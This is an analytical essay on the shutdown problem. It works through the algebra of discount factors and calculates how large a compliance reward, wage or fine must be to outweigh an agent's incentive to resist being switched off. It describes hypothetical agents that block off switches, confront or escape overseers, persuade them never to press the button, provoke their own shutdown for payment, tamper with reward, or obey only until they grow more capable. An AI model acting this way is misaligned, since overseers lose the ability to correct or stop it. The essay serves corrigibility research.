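# Whether short-term compliance rewards can offset long-horizon incentives to resist shutdown

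## What are the two incentives, and how does a discount factor weigh them?

The shutdown problem is the problem of building an artificial agent that lets people switch it off. It hardly arises for simple machines, because they can't get around an off switch. A more capable system might, for example, disable the switch or talk its operators out of pressing it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its modern form in *Corrigibility* (2015). They argued that an agent with almost any objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more of that objective by continuing to run.

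Designers already train many agents with reward, so one natural remedy for resistance to shutdown is a compliance reward, which the agent receives for obeying or deferring to an authorised overseer, or for accepting shutdown by one. This competes with a second incentive, the reward the agent could still collect by staying on. The compliance reward typically comes once and soon. The reward from staying on may be small at each step, but it can accumulate over a very long future. Whether the compliance reward is enough to offset it depends on how heavily the agent weights future reward.

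The formulas and theorems about this trade-off describe an ideal reward maximiser, an agent whose only goal is reward and which always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Trained systems may be quite different, and only experiments can show how far the theory applies to them.

### Reward over time

In reinforcement learning, time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action; it then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The reward for doing its ordinary job is the task reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) defines the agent's aim as maximising cumulative reward over the long run. Over an endless future a plain sum can be infinite, so the usual practice is to shrink each reward according to its delay. If r_t is the reward t steps from now, the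 discounted return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the textbook term for such an agent is myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as near ones.

Changing γ alone can reverse a decision. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example of a fork whose right-hand branch yields rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on successive steps. The return from that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 at γ = 0, peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at γ = 1. The agent takes the right-hand branch only for intermediate values of γ, because a very short-sighted agent gives almost no weight to the 50 and a very patient one gives almost full weight to the loss that follows. More patience therefore need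 not push a choice steadily in one direction, which matters when interpreting theorems about patience and shutdown.

### Why staying on is worth something

The standard way to represent shutdown is as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always yields zero reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that for a value-maximising agent this is equivalent to death in the literal sense, where the agent stops perceiving and acting. They concluded that an agent needs no explicit representation of death to reason about it effectively, because it can count every later reward as zero.

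Consider an office robot that delivers one cup of coffee per step and earns 1 unit of reward for each cup. If someone reaches for its off switch and presses it, every later term in the robot's sum becomes zero, but if the robot blocks her hand, those terms stay at 1. The robot has no built-in fear of death or reward for surviving, but staying on lets it deliver more cups. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead to counter the view that a machine would resist only if someone explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. The argument assumes that the robot can affect the switch, knows it can, and values later cups, since a myopic robot gains nothing from cups it would deliver after the present step.

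What the robot stands to lose is its continuation value: the discounted reward it expects if nobody shuts it down. With a constant task reward r at every step, that is

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

The "almost" in "almost any objective" is needed because the sign of the reward matters. Designers often give a maze-running robot −1 for every step it spends in the maze, so that it hurries to the exit. If shutdown counts as zero, being switched off would end the penalties just as reaching the exit does. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid certain death if rewards are non-negative (and some available action has a value other than zero), and will seek it if rewards are negative.

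Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 is thus enough to make a self-preserving agent self-destructive. The shift matters because the reward for shutdown stays at zero while the other rewards change. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward would add c/(1 − γ) to the value of every option without changing the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using the self-destructive incentive as a tripwire that would make an agent destroy itself if it became too capable, though they conceded that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

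### The effective horizon

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the continuation value is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to a discounting agent.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Steps that carry half of the total weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
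| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

The second column also gives the coffee robot's continuation value in cups. A small increase in the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the robot's loss from obeying ten times as large.

For γ near 1, about 63 per cent of the total weight falls within the effective horizon, and the rest trails off beyond it without a sharp break. Other definitions put the horizon elsewhere. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses "effective horizon" for the half-weight point in the third column and calls 1/(1 − γ) the quasi-horizon; for γ = 0.95 the two are about 14 and 20 steps. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, lets the user choose what share of the total weight to leave out. To leave out 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, an agent has to look 459 steps ahead.

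Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) that geometric discounting is appropriate if γ is the agent's probability of surviving each step. A robot that did not discount at all, but had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently at each step, would value its future exactly as a robot with γ = 0.99 does. Hutter objects that geometric discounting introduces an arbitrary time scale. The size of the incentive to resist shutdown therefore depends partly on a number that a designer picked, often for mathematical convenience, but a designer can also change that number.

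### What the payment is supposed to buy

Overseers need more than an agent that obeys commands. Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

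Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate why obedience alone falls short with a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can disobey by opening a new chat window when the user asks it to stop, or it can steer the conversation so that the user never asks. A reward for obeying commands can discourage the disobedience but not the steering. It may even encourage the chatbot to steer the user towards asking it to stop. Soares and colleagues showed that if the payoff for shutdown is high enough, an agent has reason to get its own shutdown button pressed.

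*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a more recent definition in terms of incentives. It treats an agent's goal as the reward function together with γ, and shutdown as a special case of changing that goal. A goal is corrigible if, in every situation, the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its overseers' signals could not change the goal. This requires less than the 2015 definition, because an agent could meet it and still leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired. The two definitions share the working sense of corrigible, which is that the agent accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to influence whether they happen.

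### Four things called a horizon

People use the word "horizon" for four different quantities, which causes much of the confusion in this area. The formulas above use the discount factor, a weight in the agent's objective that sets how much a distant reward is worth, whether or not the agent ever reaches it.

Training usually runs in episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze, after which everything resets. The length of an episode depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides tasks into those that last a fixed number of steps, those that end when the agent reaches some final state, and those that continue indefinitely and are scored by either discounted return or long-run average reward. When an episode is close to ending, the continuation value is limited no matter how patient the agent is. If the coffee robot's episode ends in 30 steps, the robot loses at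 most 30 cups by being shut down, even if its effective horizon is 1,000 steps.

That holds only if training does not reward effects beyond the episode. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates the "intuitive episode", the span that designers call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actually punishes the model for neglecting consequences. The two can differ. In one test that the report describes, each day counts as an episode, and an agent can either take 1 unit for itself or leave 10 units for the next day's agent. Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that simple agents trained by policy gradients, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher reward, learned to take the 1 unit. Under some settings, agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, learned to leave the 10 units, although the algorithm ignored reward from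 later episodes.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent works out the consequences of an action. It can be shorter than the period the agent is meant to optimize for. *POMRL* (2022), a study of agents that plan with a learned and therefore inaccurate model of the world, uses one discount factor for planning and a higher one for judging the results, and finds that the best planning horizon lengthens as the data improve. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still pursue distant outcomes. A chess program that searches six moves deep still plays for a win at move sixty, because the score it assigns to each position estimates how the rest of the game will go. A robot that plans one step ahead could likewise resist shutdown if it has learned from experience to assign a low score to being off.

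The reach of learned goals is the hardest of the four to observe. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. *Scheming AIs* points out that the model could end up wanting to collect as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal might earn just as much in every ten-minute window. The gradient (the signal by which training adjusts a model) never depends on what happens after the tenth minute, so training does not directly push the model to care about that later period, or push it to stop caring. A short episode and a low γ in training therefore do not guarantee a short-sighted agent afterwards.

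### Reward in training and what the trained agent wants

The gold-coin case rests on a distinction between the reward used in training and the trained agent's aims. For an ideal reward maximiser, the two are the same by definition. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they normally differ in deep reinforcement learning. On his account, rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. The agent learns to recognise and collect rubbish, but need not come to value the reward signal.

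*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is more agnostic about which motivations training produces. It starts from the idea that training favours whatever motivations lead to well-rewarded behaviour, and that several different ones can do so equally well. An agent might pursue reward itself, or something close to it. It might have a long-term aim and score well in order to keep its influence after training. Or it might have a mix of narrower drives, each suited to some of the situations it met in training.

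All of these agents could learn to stop on command if stopping earned a compliance reward, and an observer of the training runs might be unable to tell them apart. But their reasons for obeying later would differ. An agent that seeks reward will keep weighing the compliance reward as long as it believes the reward is still on offer. An agent with a long-term aim valued the reward only as a means to that aim. It would judge shutdown by how much it would set back the aim over whatever period the aim covers, and γ in the training algorithm may have little to do with that. The patchwork agent may not compare anything, and its habit of stopping may or may not carry over to a new setting. Deciding which of these descriptions fits present language models requires evidence about learned behaviour, because the algebra of discounting cannot settle it.

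An ideal maximiser, at least, compares two definite values. The value of obeying is the compliance reward, discounted for any delay, plus whatever the agent can expect afterwards. The value of resisting is the continuation value, adjusted for the chance that resistance fails, minus whatever the agent loses by resisting. For which rewards, horizons and kinds of agent is obeying worth more than resisting?

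## How large must a reward for compliance be?

The break-even reward depends on how the overseer gives it. She could reward the agent once, when it accepts a request to shut down, or at every step it spends under her control. She could also penalise it for resisting. In each case, the break-even amount is the reward or penalty that makes obeying and resisting equally valuable to the agent. The basic calculations assume an ideal reward maximiser that earns a constant task reward r and always succeeds if it resists.

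### One payment at shutdown

Suppose someone asks the coffee robot to shut down now. If the robot obeys, it receives a compliance reward b in the present step and nothing afterwards. If it resists, it spends the present step blocking the switch, at a cost c, and then goes back to earning r at every later step. The first of those rewards is one step away, so resisting is worth

$$-c + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - c$$

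Obeying is worth at least as much if

$$b \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - c$$

When resisting carries no penalty, the break-even reward is 9r at γ = 0.9, 99r at γ = 0.99 and 999r at γ = 0.999. Each is r less than the continuation value at the same γ, because the robot misses the current step's coffee whether it complies or resists.

If an agent loses reward by resisting, the reward needed for compliance falls by the same amount. This reduction matters less the more patient the agent is. If the robot would lose ten cups by struggling, it needs no reward for complying at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 the required reward falls only from 999r to 989r.

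The cost of avoiding shutdown, c, can also be negative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies robots that learn what a person wants by cooperating with her, considers a system that receives on shutdown what it expected to earn by continuing. If avoiding the shutdown button is slightly worse for the system than using it, the system lets people shut it down. But the system might benefit slightly from using the button's hardware or computing power for something else, in which case it avoids shutdown. A reward set exactly at break-even is therefore only as reliable as the designer's estimate of c.

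If the job has a fixed end, with N steps left and no discounting, the condition becomes b ≥ Nr − c. For the robot with 30 cups still to deliver, the required reward is 30r, and discounting at γ = 0.999 lowers it only to 29.5r. The same calculation applies to a temporary pause. If the robot knows that the overseer will switch it back on after ten steps, a reward of 9.5r is enough at γ = 0.99.

### A wage for staying under oversight

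A capable agent can resist shutdown before anyone requests it. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models such an agent as an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad, human-level abilities or better). At each step, people shut it down with probability p. At any step, it can instead confront them. If it does, it gives up that step's reward and incurs a one-time penalty C, but nobody can ever shut it down afterward.

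An agent that never confronts anyone has a probability of (1 − p)^t of still running after t steps. Its expected total is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), so the chance of shutdown works like additional discounting. Saklakov's agent receives no compliance reward, but it is easy to add a wage w that stops as soon as the agent escapes oversight. Obeying is then worth (r + w)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and confronting is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. Obeying wins if

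$$w \ \ge\ \bigl(1-\gamma(1-p)\bigr)\left(\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C\right) - r$$

With C = 0 the right-hand side simplifies to

$$r\left(\frac{\gamma^2 p}{1-\gamma} - (1-\gamma)\right)$$

For a patient agent, the required compliance reward is roughly r times the probability of shutdown, p, times the effective horizon. If p = 0.01, the agent needs no compliance reward at γ = 0.9, about 0.97r per step at γ = 0.99, and about 10r per step at γ = 0.999, which is ten times the reward for the work itself.

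Saklakov's own results answer the question of when an unpaid agent would confront people. For C = 0, the critical discount factor above which it does so is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{1-\sqrt{p}}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

The first form is Saklakov's. The second follows because 1 − p = (1 − √p)(1 + √p), and it also covers p = 1, where the first form is 0/0. The threshold is about 0.91 at p = 0.01 and about 0.76 at p = 0.1, and it never falls below 0.5. Even an agent certain to be off after the current step would rather collect r now than give it up for a future it values at less than r.

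The critical cost is the largest C at which an unpaid agent would still confront people:

$$C^* = r\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\right)$$

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 the two terms are 99 and 50.25, so the critical cost is 48.75r. For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 it is only 3.74r. The algebra is correct, but Saklakov's table of scenarios wrongly labels an agent with γ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and C = 0 as roughly indifferent. By the model's figures, that agent would earn a quarter less from confrontation than from obeying.

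The critical cost and the wage measure the same gap. A wage of 0.97r per step, discounted and weighted by the chance that the agent is still running, totals 48.75r. This is about half of the 99r that the overseer would have to give at the moment of shutdown, because an agent under oversight still expects about 50r of ordinary task reward before shutdown.

The wage needed for compliance rises with p, so it is highest for the agents that overseers most expect to switch off. At γ = 0.99, an increase in p from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the wage from 0.97r to 9.8r. There may also be a feedback loop. Saklakov argues that an overseer has reason to shut an agent down first if she knows it would lose nothing by confronting her. If the agent expects this, its p rises and the old wage is no longer enough.

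A wage also affects only the agent's decision about whether to resist in advance. Once the overseer begins a shutdown, the wage is about to end. If the agent can still resist at that point, it gains nothing by obeying and 99r by resisting. Saklakov's model excludes this possibility by assuming that every attempted shutdown succeeds. A single payment of 99r at shutdown would cover both decisions. The agent would then value staying under oversight at 99.5r, slightly more than the 99r it could get by confronting people.

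Compliance is far cheaper when the overseer never shuts down an agent that obeys. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, describes a simulated agent that can either do its own task for reward r or bring water to people who ask for it. A supervisor ends the agent's run if it neglects a request, and the agent can spend one step disabling the supervisor. If requests arrive with probability p per step, the smallest payment per request at which the agent leaves the supervisor in place is

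$$\frac{\gamma^3 p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}\, r$$

The required reward is about 0.82r at γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5. As γ approaches 1, it rises toward r but never exceeds it, whereas the reward required for accepting shutdown grows without limit. Balogh's agent loses one step of its own work with each request, while the coffee robot loses all of its future work when it is shut down. The very large rewards therefore come from the permanence of shutdown, not from patience alone.

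### A fine for resisting

The overseer could also leave obedience unpaid and fine the agent an amount F if she catches it resisting. If she catches it with probability q, the expected fine is qF, and it deters the agent if

$$F \ \ge\ \frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - c\right)$$

An overseer can combine the fine with a payment at shutdown. An ideal maximiser compares only the totals, so b + qF must be at least γr/(1 − γ) − c. The split between payment and fine doesn't affect this decision, though it can affect others.

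The table gives the break-even amounts when resisting has no cost of its own.

| Discount factor γ | One payment at shutdown | Wage per step, p = 0.01 | Fine, q = 0.5 | Fine, q = 0.1 | Fine, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9r | none | 18r | 90r | 900r |
| 0.95 | 19r | 0.13r | 38r | 190r | 1,900r |
| 0.99 | 99r | 0.97r | 198r | 990r | 9,900r |
| 0.999 | 999r | 9.98r | 1,998r | 9,990r | 99,900r |

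The division by q comes from the economics of law enforcement. This way of modelling deterrence began with Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, which does not assume that people obey the law and studies what societies spend on preventing offences and catching offenders. To someone who cares only about the average outcome, a one-in-ten chance of a 1,000-dollar fine is as bad as a certain fine of 100 dollars. It therefore seems that a society could spend less on police by raising fines.

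An ideal reward maximiser cares only about the average, so the argument fits it better than it fits people. But the argument assumes that the overseer can collect the fine. She may be unable to fine an agent that has escaped her control, and the most capable agents are probably also the hardest to catch.

The overseer can lower the required fine by also switching off any agent she catches, since the agent then keeps its future rewards only with probability 1 − q. At γ = 0.99, the fine falls from 198r to 99r for q = 0.5, but only from 990r to 891r for q = 0.1. If detection is certain and immediate, she needs no fine, because resistance gains the agent nothing.

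The fine must be larger if the overseer makes mistakes. If she wrongly fines obedient agents with probability f, q − f replaces q in the formula, because only the difference between the two probabilities deters disobedience. With q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the fine at γ = 0.99 doubles from 990r to 1,980r. *ROSARL* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning that relies on reward alone for safety, reaches a similar conclusion for accidents. It derives a penalty large enough to make an agent minimise its chance of ending in an unsafe state. The penalty depends on the size of the environment and on its controllability, meaning the smallest difference that the agent's choice of policy makes to its chance of reaching a safe goal. More random outcomes reduce controllability and so increase the penalty needed.

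Late detection has a cost of its own. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how heavily to penalise simulated robots for states such as falling over, when a bad action leads to the fall only some steps later. If the bad state follows within H steps and the robot then pays a penalty at every step for ever, each payment must exceed

$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

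where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards. The factor 1/γ^H makes up for the robot's discounting of the delay.

The same formula applies to an overseer who always discovers resistance, but only after H steps, and who then switches the agent off and fines it. If task rewards lie between 0 and r and γ = 0.99, the equivalent single fine is about 11r for a delay of 10 steps, 173r for 100 steps and 15,000r for 500 steps. In this case, a more patient agent is easier to deter. At γ = 0.999, a delay of 500 steps requires a fine of only about 650r, because the agent discounts the distant fine less and loses the rewards it would have earned after discovery.

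Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, derived a threshold that combines these effects. In their model an AI agent chooses at each step between acting on its own and asking, while a human chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts a small cost for asking, another for overseeing, and a large penalty λ for any unsafe action. They assume that every joint policy that is not perfectly safe leads to a violation with probability at least η. Safety then pays if

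$$\lambda \ >\ \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}$$

The numerator divided by 1 − γ is the largest loss that permanent caution can cause. With costs of 0.1 each, the values used in a small simulated world, and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 20 if unsafe policies always lead to a violation and 2,000 if they do so one time in a hundred. The proof does not discount later violations, although a violation H steps from now counts for only γ^H as much as an immediate one. For late violations, the threshold must therefore be multiplied by 1/γ^H, the same factor that appears in the result of Thomas and colleagues.

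### When the task reward grows

A constant r is a convenient assumption and often a poor one, since an agent that learns or gains resources can earn more at each step than at the one before. If the task reward grows by a fraction g per step, the agent's reward t steps from now is r(1 + g)^t, and with costless resistance the break-even payment becomes

$$b \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma(1+g)}{1-\gamma(1+g)}\, r$$

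Growth has the same effect as a higher discount factor. At γ = 0.95, the payment is 19r without growth. With growth of 4 per cent per step, γ(1 + g) is 0.988 and the payment rises to about 82r. At 5.3 per cent, the product exceeds 1, so the sum no longer converges and no finite payment is enough. For an agent with γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1 per cent per step has the same result.

The payment must also grow with the task reward. An offer of 82r that is correct today will be too small after 18 steps, because the task reward and the break-even payment will both have doubled. Balogh's example shows that a larger fixed penalty postpones failure but doesn't rule it out. The agent chooses between bringing someone water, for a reward of 3, and doing its own task, which carries a penalty if someone comes to harm. With penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000, the agent makes the harmful choice once the task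 reward exceeds 4, 13 and 1,003 respectively.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on designing agents that follow norms, advises against treating violations as a deduction from reward. If reward has no upper limit, a deduction can't guarantee that the agent will never find a violation worthwhile. The paper's agent instead estimates future violations and future reward separately, and considers reward only when choosing among the options with the fewest expected violations.

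A finite penalty can be enough if the agent's reward has a known limit. Balogh proved that if the agent's value for every option lies between −M and M, a penalty above 2M always works and a smaller one may not. The penalty must cover the worst case, in which the permitted option is worth −M and the forbidden one is worth M. For task rewards between −r and r per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, M is 100r, so the penalty must exceed 200r. Designers who can cap the reward per step can calculate a sufficient penalty in advance, provided that the cap still holds for an agent that has escaped their control.

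### Weaker assumptions

Resistance often fails, which can make the required compliance reward much smaller. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt ends in shutdown without the compliance reward. The break-even compliance reward is then sγr/(1 − γ) − c. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has a one-in-ten chance of success and loses nothing by trying (c = 0) needs 9.9r. This holds only if the overseer can recognise failed attempts and withhold the compliance reward after them. If she rewards every agent that ends up switched off, the agent can resist and still collect the compliance reward if it fails, so the break-even amount returns to 99r.

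An agent may also become better at resisting. Saklakov shows that if confronting people brings a fixed loss and is certain to succeed, the agent does best to do it either immediately or never. He notes that this could change if waiting reduced the loss or made success more likely. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an agent that would lose 50r by resisting needs no reward for complying. If its abilities improve until it would lose only 10r, it needs 0.77r per step. Early good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of later good behaviour, since without a reward the same agent would rationally obey at first and resist once its abilities had improved.

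The required reward is also very sensitive to γ when γ is near 1. If a designer offers 99r because she believes γ is 0.99, but the agent behaves as if γ were 0.995, the reward is only about half of what is needed. A designer who is unsure of γ has to set the reward for the most patient agent she considers plausible. If γ is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.999, the average required reward of 549r is more than the first agent needs and too little for the second. Other risks to the agent's future reduce the required reward. An agent with γ = 0.999 that also has a 1 per cent chance per step of breaking down needs about 90r instead of 999r.

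None of these quantities is known exactly, so a sensible overseer would set the reward above the break-even amount. Saklakov counts an incentive to confront people as significant only if it exceeds 5 per cent of the value of cooperating, and concedes that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the threshold is about 2.5r. To favour compliance by the same margin, an overseer would have to add that much to the discounted total of the reward.

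These figures also assume that the agent values a unit of compliance reward as much as a unit of task reward. If training left it weighting compliance reward half as much, every compliance reward would have to double. If the agent can tamper with its own reward, a larger compliance reward may achieve nothing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the agent could otherwise earn. He proves that no single reward function can make agents meet all the 2015 conditions for corrigibility in every environment that contains this tampering action, a shutdown action, and catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. A larger compliance reward would raise the maximum the agent could otherwise earn, but the tampered reward is by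 definition more than twice that maximum.

Nayebi proposes instead to score the agent separately on deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task performance, and to weight the scores so heavily in that order that deference always wins within a single round. Over many rounds the future can still outweigh it. Breaking a rule now might change the agent's later rewards by as much as

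$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where B_max is an upper limit on the reward in one round. His theorem for repeated interaction therefore requires the margins by which the safety scores win a single round to exceed this amount, which at γ = 0.99 is 198 times B_max.

No choice of weights can satisfy that requirement for a patient agent. B_max includes the weight on deference, so the margin for deference can never reach 2B_max, and the condition fails unless γ is below 0.5. The same condition applies to the smaller margin for low impact, which lowers the limit on γ to 1/9. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but a larger weight on deference also raises B_max. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a patient agent with these scores might still defer, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover any agent whose effective horizon is longer than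 about 1.1 steps.

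## Does it matter when and how the reward is paid?

Whether a compliance reward works depends on its size and on when and how the overseer gives it. Some rewards don't affect the agent's choice between obeying and resisting, however large they are. Others make obeying worthwhile but also give the agent a reason to provoke requests, get itself shut down, or manipulate the overseer.

### Rewards that cancel out

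A robot that earns reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The added rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they rewarded for riding towards a goal but did not punish for riding away from it. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the problem to a short track on which every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward gives an extra 3. A step forward followed by a step back gives a net reward of 1, so the cyclist can earn more by going back and forth for ever than by finishing.

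Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential adds to the reward, and moving back subtracts the same amount. If the potentials along Klassen's track are 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of −2, as they did without shaping.

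Over a path from state s₀ to state s_N, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every course of action by the same amount, so the best one does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best course of action without further assumptions about the environment.

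A compliance reward of this form cannot make an agent obey if resisting was optimal without it. Suppose someone asks the coffee robot to shut down, with γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1. Obeying is worth 0 to the robot and resisting is worth 99. The designer now gives the off state a potential of 200 and every other state a potential of 0. The robot receives 0.99 × 200 = 198 when it shuts down, twice the break-even reward. But each further step in the off state adds 0.99 × 200 − 200 = −2, and the discounted total of these penalties is −198, so obeying is still worth 0.

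Shaping does affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. A high potential for the off state is thus an initial guess that being off is valuable, which the robot corrects with experience. If training stopped early, the robot might still obey because of that guess, but further training would remove the habit.

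Good shaping can even teach an agent to resist sooner. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. For the coffee robot, this is 100 while it works undisturbed, 99 when it faces a request it can resist, and 0 when it is off. With these potentials, the robot immediately receives −99 for obeying and 0 for resisting, so even a robot that considered only the current step would resist.

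### The trap at the end of an episode

The cancellation depends on the −2 penalties that the robot receives while it is off. If the training program ends the episode at shutdown, the robot never receives those penalties and keeps the whole 198, so obeying beats resisting by 99. The shaping reward has then become a real incentive to obey, perhaps without the designer noticing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this happens because shaping subtracts each state's potential at the next step, and the last state of an episode has no next step.

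*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the error with a choice between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step does not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. Grześ solves it by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it stops at a time limit, which can happen in any state.

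If the off state has a potential of zero, the robot no longer receives anything extra for shutting down. A potential above the robot's continuation value of 100r gives it a reason to obey, but also changes its objective. Researchers who find that an agent accepts shutdown after shaping should therefore check the potential at the end of the episode before attributing the result to shaping.

The classical guarantee also assumes that the potentials stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in current systems both the learner and the information guiding it change during training. If a designer raises the potential of a state while the agent is in it, the agent loses more on leaving than it gained on arriving, unless the program deducts only the old amount.

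### What else a real payment rewards

A real payment gives the agent a new source of reward, which it may be able to collect more often by causing pauses. Suppose the overseer sometimes pauses the coffee robot for ten steps and pays it each time it obeys. At γ = 0.99, a payment of about 9.5r is enough to make obeying worthwhile. But if the robot can cause a pause by spilling a cup, it can collect the payment once every twelve steps (one for the spill, one for obeying and ten for the pause). This beats steady work if the payment exceeds about 11.5r. If the robot can cause a pause without losing a cup, the threshold falls to about 10.5r.

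This is similar to the circling cyclist's loop. The overseer could charge the robot each time it goes back to work, but only the payment minus the charge affects the robot's incentives. A charge equal to the payment would also remove the reason to obey.

The range is narrower for permanent shutdown. The robot obeys if the reward is at least 99r, but above 100r it does better to get itself switched off immediately than to go on working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* illustrates the harm to the overseer with a robot that has the correct reward function with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. If the robot always follows a shutdown command, the human can switch off the faulty version and expect 0.9 units of value. If the robot instead has a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working correctly, and the human gets nothing.

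An overseer who is unsure how patient the agent is cannot simply set the reward high enough for the most patient one. A reward of 999r would get an agent with γ = 0.999 to comply, but it would lead one with γ = 0.99 to try to get itself shut down at once, perhaps by doing something alarming.

A wage for staying under oversight avoids this particular problem, because the agent loses the wage when it is shut down. For the same reason, it gives the agent more to lose from shutdown. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that people shut the robot down with probability p = 0.01 at each step. Without a wage, staying under oversight is worth about 50r. If the robot could talk the overseer out of ever pressing the button, its future would be worth 100r, a gain of about 50r. A wage of w = r doubles both values, to about 100r and 200r, and so doubles the gain from persuasion to about 100r. In general, the gain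 is

$$\frac{\gamma p\,(r+w)}{(1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\gamma(1-p)\bigr)}$$

The table compares the wage with payments at shutdown, assuming the robot gives up one step's reward to escape and none to use persuasion. Negative numbers are losses.

| Compliance reward | Value of staying under oversight | Gain from escaping | Gain from persuading the overseer never to press the button | Gain from being shut down now |
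|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3r | 48.7r | 49.7r | −50.3r |
| Wage of r per step | 100.5r | −1.5r | 99.5r | −100.5r |
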